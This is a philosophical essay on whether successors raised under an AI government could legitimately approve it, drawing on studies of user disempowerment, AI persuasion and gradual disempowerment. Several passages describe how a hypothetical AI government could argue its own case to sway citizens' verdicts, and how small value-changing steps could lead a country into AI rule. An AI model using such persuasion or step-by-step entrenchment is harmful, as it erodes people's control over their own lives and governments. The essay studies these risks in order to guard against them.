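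*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.5 million conversations with Claude to examine how talking with an AI assistant may weaken people's control over their own lives. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a third, Duvenaud, doubts that formal human control over AI would last. In the paper, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it, and then submit text that does not express what she thinks.

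Researchers can rarely tell from a private conversation whether this has happened, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for it. Even the most common severe form, in which a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Counting milder cases too, the potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked the assistant for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word.

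The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. If the pattern holds more widely, immediate approval is a poor way to detect this kind of harm, and can even be higher where the potential for harm is greater. Some users changed their minds after sending messages that the assistant had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Their regret is more informative than their first reaction, because they could compare the messages with how they usually spoke to the people they loved.

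The ratings come only from users who chose to give feedback, who may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the high ratings could reflect a genuine wish to defer to someone else. The increase they found in potentially disempowering conversations between late 2024 and late 2025 may reflect a change in who gives feedback.

The definition is also limited because it can identify an assistant that leads a person away from her values, but not a government that determined what those values would be. A successor who knows exactly how the AI government works, gives self-rule a weight of 0.3 and lives accordingly has accurate beliefs, and her judgements and actions fit her values. By this definition she is not disempowered, even if the government determined those values.

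An AI government could also influence the verdict more directly by arguing its own case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

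Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points compared with the control group, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when it was made to write as briefly and slowly as a person. The researchers take this as evidence that the AI persuades by supplying more information faster. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a charity.

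Among participants who at first opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI government could convert 48 percent of its critics before they gave their verdict on the charter. The discerning successors would then approve of a bad handover with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.48 = 0.64 instead of 0.30, and of a good one with probability 0.97. Given their approval, the probability that the handover was good would fall from 0.76 to 0.60. The danger is a system that argues equally well for a bad charter, whereas a government that argued honestly and only when it had a good case could make the verdict more accurate.

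The participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, so these figures do not show how long the new opinions lasted. A lifetime of news and schooling from the same source could have a much larger effect than a fourteen-minute conversation about one policy, or it could make people wary.

None of the three studies measures a change across generations. Levitt followed people for six months, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions within one sitting, and Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations. All the participants had formed their values before the study began. To learn about later generations, researchers would have to compare children who grew up under AI control with similar children who did not, and no country has yet provided such a group. That comparison could show how much people's values had changed and how readily they approved of their upbringing.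 Researchers would still need a separate standard to judge whether the change was good.

### Which verdict has authority

If both verdicts are weak evidence, it matters more whether either has authority. Agar argues that a person's attitudes before a transformation should take priority when she decides whether to undergo it. He explains when a later self does have authority in an open letter to the philosopher John Danaher, *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014). He points out that responsible parents do not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasively she argues, because the adult she will become will be better informed and might reject the choice. But Agar adds that her future self has this authority partly because most children want to grow up. An adult who does not expect to become vastly more intelligent can refuse to let an imaginary superior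 version of herself decide whether her marriage or her love of Jane Austen's novels has value.

The charter example meets neither condition, because the predecessors do not want to become like the successors, and the successors are not better informed or more rational than the predecessors. Agar's argument therefore supports the predecessors' right to refuse. But he also says that people who expect radical enhancement should judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves would know. By the same reasoning, a country convinced by Sutton that AI succession is inevitable might have to start deferring to its successors. Anyone who spread that belief could then shift authority towards the successors before any succession had taken place.

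Agar thinks that being a posthuman or a chimpanzee is not objectively inferior to being human, but that it would be wrong for him to become either, given what he values. It seems to follow that a posthuman, or a successor, could be equally right to refuse to become like him. Each side can rationally prefer its own state without having to show that the other is mistaken.

Agar's position has less bearing on people born after the change. When Danaher raises the case of children who are posthuman from birth, Agar agrees that they would not lose anything they valued. He replies only that their parents may reasonably prefer human children, with whom they could have a closer relationship, unless having posthuman ones were the only way to avoid an apocalypse. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, uses this gap to defend radical enhancement. Each generation would make only a moderate change, some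 of it before birth or in infancy, so that nobody's abilities rose too far above their level at about age two. Every generation could then approve of the next step by its own values, although the first would have been horrified by the result. So giving priority to the attitudes people hold before a change does not protect the first generation's attitudes for long.

Bernard Williams defended a human standpoint more broadly in his 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*. Like Samuel, he denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans matter or don't. He thought that humans can only decide what matters as humans, and that this doesn't make their special concern for one another a prejudice like racism. He imagined benevolent aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies, who have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict. They propose to painlessly rid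 humans of their prejudices and some of their other peculiarities. Williams thought that people would have to ask which side they were on, and that they need not join the aliens just because the aliens were wiser.

His aliens closely resemble the AI government in the charter example, and by the reasoning in his reply, the predecessors could refuse without proving that the charter is worse from a neutral standpoint. Like Samuel's objection, though, his reply has little force against successors who are human too. It would count more heavily against an AI system that claimed the right to judge the handover on behalf of everyone. Loyalty to one's own way of life also needs limits. Segregationists' loyalty to theirs gave them no right to keep segregation, because it could not give them authority over the people they excluded.

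The successors might approve of the decision, but philosophers disagree about whether approval can justify the decision that produced it. John Rawls considered a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical beliefs with new ones. The patient then sincerely endorses both the new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought that her endorsement would not justify what the psychiatrist did. Howard thinks he dismisses it too quickly, because all values have causes, and the patient might later have good independent reasons for her new view. Howard also cites Gerald Dworkin, who compares parents' restrictions to a wager that their children will one day see that the restrictions were wise. A child who hates piano practice may be grateful for it at thirty, and few people would say that her parents wronged her.

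The comparison with parents is reasonable for children born under the charter, since somebody has to decide how to bring them up, but not for adults who voted against the charter. Their situation is closer to that of Rawls's patient, and their descendants' gratitude does not replace the consent they refused to give.

Even the successors may approve of less than it seems. Howard describes a father who gambles his child's modest college fund on slot machines and wins four times as much. The child can gladly accept the money and still think the father should never have taken the risk. Similarly, a successor who enjoys the comfort of life under the charter might believe that parliament had no right to adopt it against the wishes of most citizens. If researchers asked her only whether she was glad to live under it, they would record her as approving.

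Each generation can therefore decide only for itself. The predecessors can refuse to let an AI system govern them, and nobody can override that refusal by predicting that their successors will be pleased. But they cannot bind their successors to self-rule forever. If the successors have honest information and a real alternative, they can decide to keep the charter, though their approval does not show that their predecessors were wrong to oppose it.

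## Small reversible steps and unnoticed drift

Successors have a real alternative only if their country can still leave the charter. The country could try to protect that alternative by moving towards AI government a little at a time and turning back if it disliked the results. Ullmann-Margalit recommends something similar for people facing big decisions. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man might live with him first. An academic offered a chair in a country she has never visited might teach there for a term, then return for a year with her family before deciding.

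Each step is an ordinary decision that she can undo, so the strategy removes what Ullmann-Margalit considers the two heaviest burdens of opting, the sudden break with one's old life and the impossibility of going back. It isn't always available, since nobody can become a parent for a trial period.

Ullmann-Margalit adds that when the academic finally decides, she will probably no longer see the decision as a big one. This may be because she has learned what the new life is like and found that it suits her. Or the year abroad may already have changed her, so that she is no longer the person who was unsure. She may not be able to tell which explanation is right.

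### Drifting and converting

A person drifts when she knows she is making decisions but never sees that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people locking themselves into a career or a marriage through a series of growing commitments, without ever making a definite decision about it. They also report a study that found lawbreakers often arrive at a life of crime the same way. Ullmann-Margalit thinks the fictional Effi Briest drifts into her disastrous affair, while Anna Karenina opts for hers.

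From the outside, drifting can look like the strategy of small steps. Suppose two women each move in with a man, open a joint account with him and follow him to his home town. One has decided to see how she feels after a year, and has kept her old flat. The other gave hers up because the rent seemed a waste. The first woman is aware of what is at stake and has a way back, and the second has neither. But a person can have one without the other. Someone might know that she is changing her life and still give up her flat, while someone else might keep hers for years without once thinking of returning.

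By inference, the same is true of a country. A country that lets an AI system draft its decisions on benefit claims, then make them, then set the budget, might be testing AI government or drifting into it. To tell which, it would help to know whether parliament said in advance what would make the country stop, and whether the country still employs people who could do the work.

Ullmann-Margalit thinks an informed observer can sometimes accuse a drifter of deceiving herself, because the drifter ignores signs that her first commitment will lead to something she can't reverse. This charge is harder to apply to a country, because some citizens may see where the steps lead while others don't. A minister who wants the full charter but expects voters to refuse it could present each step as a minor reform, so that voters drift into an outcome the minister planned.

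A person who converts knows that her life is about to change greatly but feels that she has no choice, and afterwards she condemns her earlier life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy converted in this sense when he went to live as a peasant. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler changed their religion without converting in this sense. They became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, so they had reasons and could weigh them, whereas a convert is moved mostly by causes and motives that she has not weighed. Predecessors who came to see elections as a barbaric custom would resemble converts, but most successors who saw them that way would not, because they would never have lived the life they condemned.

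### A chain of improvements

Suppose the country reaches the charter in three steps, ten years apart. First, an AI system drafts decisions about benefits, taxes and hospital places for officials to approve. Next, the system makes those decisions itself and parliament can overrule it. Finally, the country adopts the charter. Living with each step lowers the weight people give self-rule, from 0.7 when they decide on the first step to 0.5 at the second and 0.3 at the third.

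| | Self-rule | Comfort and security | Total if self-rule has weight 0.7 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old order | 8 | 4 | 6.80 | 6.00 | 5.20 |
| The system drafts | 7.5 | 5.3 | 6.84 | 6.40 | 5.96 |
| The system decides | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.53 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| The charter | 2 | 9 | 4.10 | 5.50 | 6.90 |

At the first decision, people score staying as they are at 6.80 and taking the step at 6.84. At the second, the scores are 6.40 and 6.55, and at the third, 6.57 and 6.90. Each time, people vote for the option that is better by the values they hold at that point. But the people who took the first step would score the final result at 4.1, compared with 6.8 for staying as they were.

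They would have stopped after one step, because the second loses 0.31 by their weights. The people who took the second step would have refused the third, which loses 1.05 by their weights. The country can end up with the charter without any deception, because each decision changes the people who make the next one.

The last column shows how this history looks to people who give self-rule a weight of 0.3. They see three improvements in a row and could sincerely teach their children that the country had made steady progress. But a similar series of steps could lead from the charter back to the old order. Suppose the scores went from (2, 9) to (3.5, 8.4), then to (6, 6.5) and finally to (8, 4), while the weight on self-rule rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7. Each step would again be a gain by the weights people held when they took it. A record of unbroken improvement is therefore weak evidence in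 favor of the order it led to, and this applies equally to the old order that the predecessors want to keep.

Even a free and permanent right to undo every step would make no difference here, because the country would never prefer to go back. At the second decision, returning to the old order would score 6.0 and staying put would score 6.4. At the third, returning would score 5.2 and staying put 6.57.

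The first voters could avoid the result by looking ahead. If the first step is also the last, they gain 0.04, and if it leads to the charter, they lose 2.7. They should refuse the step if the chance that it leads to the charter is above 0.04/2.74, or about 1.5 percent. This reasoning could block almost any reform, though, so voters need some evidence that the step would change people's weights before they rely on it. The reasoning is also weaker when the first step does more good. If drafting by AI were worth a full point to the first voters, they should accept it unless the chance that it leads to the charter was above 1/3.7, or about 27 percent.

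### What a way back is worth

Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later an option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the case of developing a natural area, which nobody can undo. Suppose a dam would be worth 10 with probability 0.7, but would destroy something irreplaceable, for a net loss of 20, with probability 0.3. Building it now has an expected value of

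0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

so a simple calculation recommends building. But suppose a survey next year will show which case is the true one. If the planners wait and then build only in the good case, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 6, even for planners who don't mind risk.

In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied how people value flexibility when they are unsure what they will want. Someone booking a table for next week may be equally likely to want fish or meat. If the dish she wants is worth 10 points to her and the other is worth 4, a restaurant that serves only fish is worth 7 on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. She should be willing to give up to 3 points to keep both dishes available.

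The dam's planners are waiting for facts and the diner is waiting to see what her taste will be, but both can rely on the later choice to serve the purpose they kept it open for. The diner doesn't care which taste she turns out to have. A predecessor who insists on a right to leave the charter can't rely on the later choice in this way, because he wants people to leave if the charter goes badly by his standards, and his successors will decide by their own.

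Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a handover turns out badly by the predecessors' standards, and that this would cost 100 points, all of which a reversal would save. If people would use the right to reverse in nine bad cases out of ten, the right is worth

0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27

If their preferences have changed so much that they would use it only one time in ten, it is worth 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3. The law is the same in both cases, but if keeping officials trained and courts working in case people want to return costs 10 points, the country should pay for it only in the first.

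People also have to be able to use the right to go back. Suppose they would want to return after half of all bad results, and the country would still have the skills to do so in one in five of those cases. It would then return after only one bad result in ten. Lack of desire and lack of skills can also reinforce each other, because people who never expect to go back will see little point in paying for the skills.

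Refusing the charter for now keeps more options open. If refusing doesn't change how people weigh their values, they can still adopt the charter in twenty years for the same reasons they would have today, whereas adopting it now may remove their motive for leaving it later.

Splitting the decision into steps could also make people feel they can still turn back when they can't. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) ask why big decisions are so painful. The difficulty of the calculation doesn't explain it, since people enjoy hard puzzles, and Penelope, in the *Odyssey*, agonizes over only two options, waiting for her husband or marrying a suitor. In earlier work with Paul, they found that most people enjoyed imagining life-changing choices they did not have to make. They suggest, but have not yet tested, that people value having several paths open and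 dread closing one themselves, which would explain why people put off big decisions or split them up. If this is right, a series of small steps might spare citizens the dread because no single step seems to close a path, even though the whole series does.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without people. Duvenaud, a co-author, explains liberal democracy by this dependence, but even an autocratic state needs willing soldiers and officials.

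AI could remove that need. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could tax their profits instead of wages. Strikes would lose their force, and a government with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing orders. People might still vote, but they would have less power to make anyone respect the result.

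Competition makes the steps towards an AI-run future hard to refuse. A firm whose staff check every decision may lose business to one that lets its AI systems decide, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. A remedy can also replace one problem with another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but their income then comes from a state that no longer depends on them.

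Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people could lose the ability to reverse a handover to AI early in the process. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, and firms stop paying for the training, before the systems can do the job. In the charter example, students might stop preparing for the civil service while the AI system was only drafting decisions. By the time the system was making the decisions, few people would be able to take over, even if the law allowed it.

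At the extreme, people could become unable to afford food or land because AI systems use those resources more profitably. In a milder version, people grow richer while their influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of making and sharing art than ever before but are marginal in the states around them. The milder version is closer to the charter, and it is harder for the people living through it to object to because their comfort keeps improving. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that culture shapes what people want, so a culture produced largely by AI systems could change the values by which people judged it.

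They argue from mechanisms and historical parallels. They propose ways to measure the loss of human influence, such as tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, but do not measure it themselves.

A company or government that tracked such figures would not be drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, since it could see how large the change was. It might still be unable to reverse the change, because that would depend on whether its staff had kept their skills and on what its competitors did.

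### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, describing feedback that makes each risk worse but neglecting feedback that could slow it down. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He also cites research on reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that people feel they are losing to someone else. Today's displaced workers may be highly skilled and better placed to organise, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike over AI.

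Jedlička expects countries to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ, and he thinks a long quiet period could end in sudden revolt. He admits that his historical cases are only analogies and that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but they expect AI-powered surveillance and policing to make it much harder.

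In this chain, resistance seems most likely when a step leaves some people clearly worse off. A single score for the whole country doesn't show these people, such as officials who lose their jobs when the system starts making decisions. They can object even if they don't remember the old order or care about self-rule. Nobody has so clear a grievance when a step makes nearly everyone a little more comfortable and slightly reduces each person's influence. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for handovers that put people out of work, and weaker for those that mainly relieve them of tasks they dislike.

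People may also resist going back. Jedlička expects some people to become attached to AI systems and cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend the systems because they love them or because their jobs depend on them.

OpenAI met resistance of this kind in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then withdrew it again in February 2026 despite further protests. The protesters may have been a small and untypical group, and they wanted one AI model instead of another, so the episode is weak evidence of how people would react to a return to life without AI. But GPT-4o had been available for only about fifteen months when OpenAI first removed it.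 If attachments can form that quickly, a country that tried an AI government for ten years should expect some of its citizens to fight to keep it.

### When one option seems inevitable

At the end of her paper, Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find it hard to face a big decision directly, so they may arrange things in their minds until one option looks "compelling and inevitable" and overshadows the rest. The decision then begins to resemble a conversion. Because it no longer feels like a choice, the person doesn't have to defend it.

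Talk about AI can have the same effect. If succession is inevitable, as Sutton claims, nobody needs to ask whether it would be good. Jedlička answers with the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He adds that predictions can influence what they predict. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction that AI will take over could likewise lead people to prepare for the takeover, which would speed it up, or to prevent it.

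However, a belief that one has no choice need not be self-deception. Suppose that if a country's rivals adopt charters and it does not, it becomes poor and has to follow their lead, scoring 5 for self-rule and 1 for comfort. With the predecessors' weights this comes to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, which is less than the 4.1 for adopting a charter too. If its rivals also refuse, staying is worth the usual 6.8. With a probability p that the rivals adopt charters, staying is worth

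6.8 − 3p

and the predecessors should adopt the charter if p is above 0.9. If every country's predecessors have the same values and all come to believe that the others will almost certainly adopt charters, they will all do so, and their belief will turn out to be true. Yet every one of them would have preferred a world in which nobody did. Each country's reasoning is sound given what it expects of the others, so the mistake would be to conclude that all of them together had no choice.

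### Keeping a way back open

Small steps are only one way to make later decisions easier. A note in *Big Decisions* cites *Second-Order Decisions*, by Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein, for more on them. That paper contrasts small, reversible steps with fixed rules, such as never drinking before dinner, and with delegation, as when a legislature leaves a decision to an agency. A handover is a delegation, so the country in the chain is taking small steps towards delegating.

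Combining the steps with a rule would protect better against drift. Before the first step, the country could write into its constitution that no AI system may appoint the judges who hear complaints against it, and that changing this requires a two-thirds vote. People whose weights had fallen to 0.5 could still repeal the rule, but they could not do so without noticing.

The country could also make each grant of authority expire after ten years unless parliament renewed it, so that no grant continued merely because nobody had reviewed it. But voters who gave self-rule a weight of 0.3 would still renew the charter, since they would score it at 6.9 and the alternative at 5.2.

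Trials in separate communities could provide both information and people to compare. The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Manor (2023), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, distinguishes two benefits of such experiments. They produce data, such as how a minimum wage affects poverty. They can also change how participants see the world, which Manor connects to the work of Paul and Ullmann-Margalit. A new minimum wage probably won't do this, but moving to an off-grid community might.

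Manor welcomes the second effect, because groups whose members think differently often solve problems better. People in a trial town might notice merits and faults of AI government that outsiders had missed, which would help a country considering the charter. But their changed outlook would also affect their verdict on the trial. Manor cites research suggesting that people tend to see whatever situation they encounter as deserved.

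This is why it matters that only part of the country changes. Manor points out that when a whole society alters its constitution, its members' outlooks may change without becoming more varied. If the whole country adopted the charter, everyone's weights might fall together, leaving nobody to notice the drop.

Trials in communities that differ in many ways should produce a wider range of outlooks, but trials in similar communities that change one thing at a time produce better data. Manor (2021), in *Experiments in Living*, argues that the case for learning from experiments does not support letting communities form as they please. A country could ask for volunteers, choose ten similar towns, and draw lots to decide which five adopt the system immediately and which five wait eight years. It could record how much weight people in all ten towns gave to self-rule beforehand and ask again every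 year. If the weight fell from 0.7 to 0.5 in the first five towns and stayed at 0.7 in the others, the country would know, before taking another step, that the system was changing the values people used to judge it.

The results might not apply to other towns, because towns that volunteer may differ from those that would have refused. Eight years is also too short to show what children raised under the system would want as adults. The trial towns would still be subject to national courts, and their residents could move to neighbouring towns, so the trial would test something milder than a charter for the whole country.

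The country could also appoint a panel of citizens who stayed outside the change, lived under the old order and kept the weights recorded at the start. They would score the three steps at 6.84, 6.53 and 4.1, so they could warn the country at the second step, when it was only 0.27 points below where it began. Popular approval would not provide this warning, because it rises throughout the chain. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher than average ratings to conversations that could weaken their control over their lives.

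A veto would give such a panel too much power, since the first generation has no right to bind later ones forever. The panel could instead have the right to pause the next step and call a vote in which the old order was one of the options. Its members would not know what the new life felt like, so they should hear from people in the trial towns. It would also be difficult to keep the panel apart from the rest of society, because its members would read the same news as everyone else, and when they died, their replacements would have to grow up somewhere that the AI system did not run.

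All of this takes time, and the two generations would disagree about whether the delay is a loss. Each year under the old order instead of the charter loses 1.7 points by the successors' weights and gains 2.7 by the predecessors'. Both would recognize some harms from delay. If the system diagnosed cancer earlier than doctors could, people in the five waiting towns would die who might have lived. That is a strong reason to introduce the diagnosis quickly, but the country could do so without also handing over its budget or its courts.

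Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI usually mean giving up something valuable, and that the more people have to give up, the harder they will try to get round the limits. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least control. They therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and think success would depend on international coordination.

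In the example with rivals, if a country thinks the others are 95 percent likely to adopt charters, it values staying as it is at 3.95, so it adopts one too. If a treaty lowered that probability to 50 percent, staying would be worth 5.3 and the country could wait for the results of its trials. It would need to check that the others were waiting too, which would be hard if they were also moving in small steps that each looked like a minor reform.
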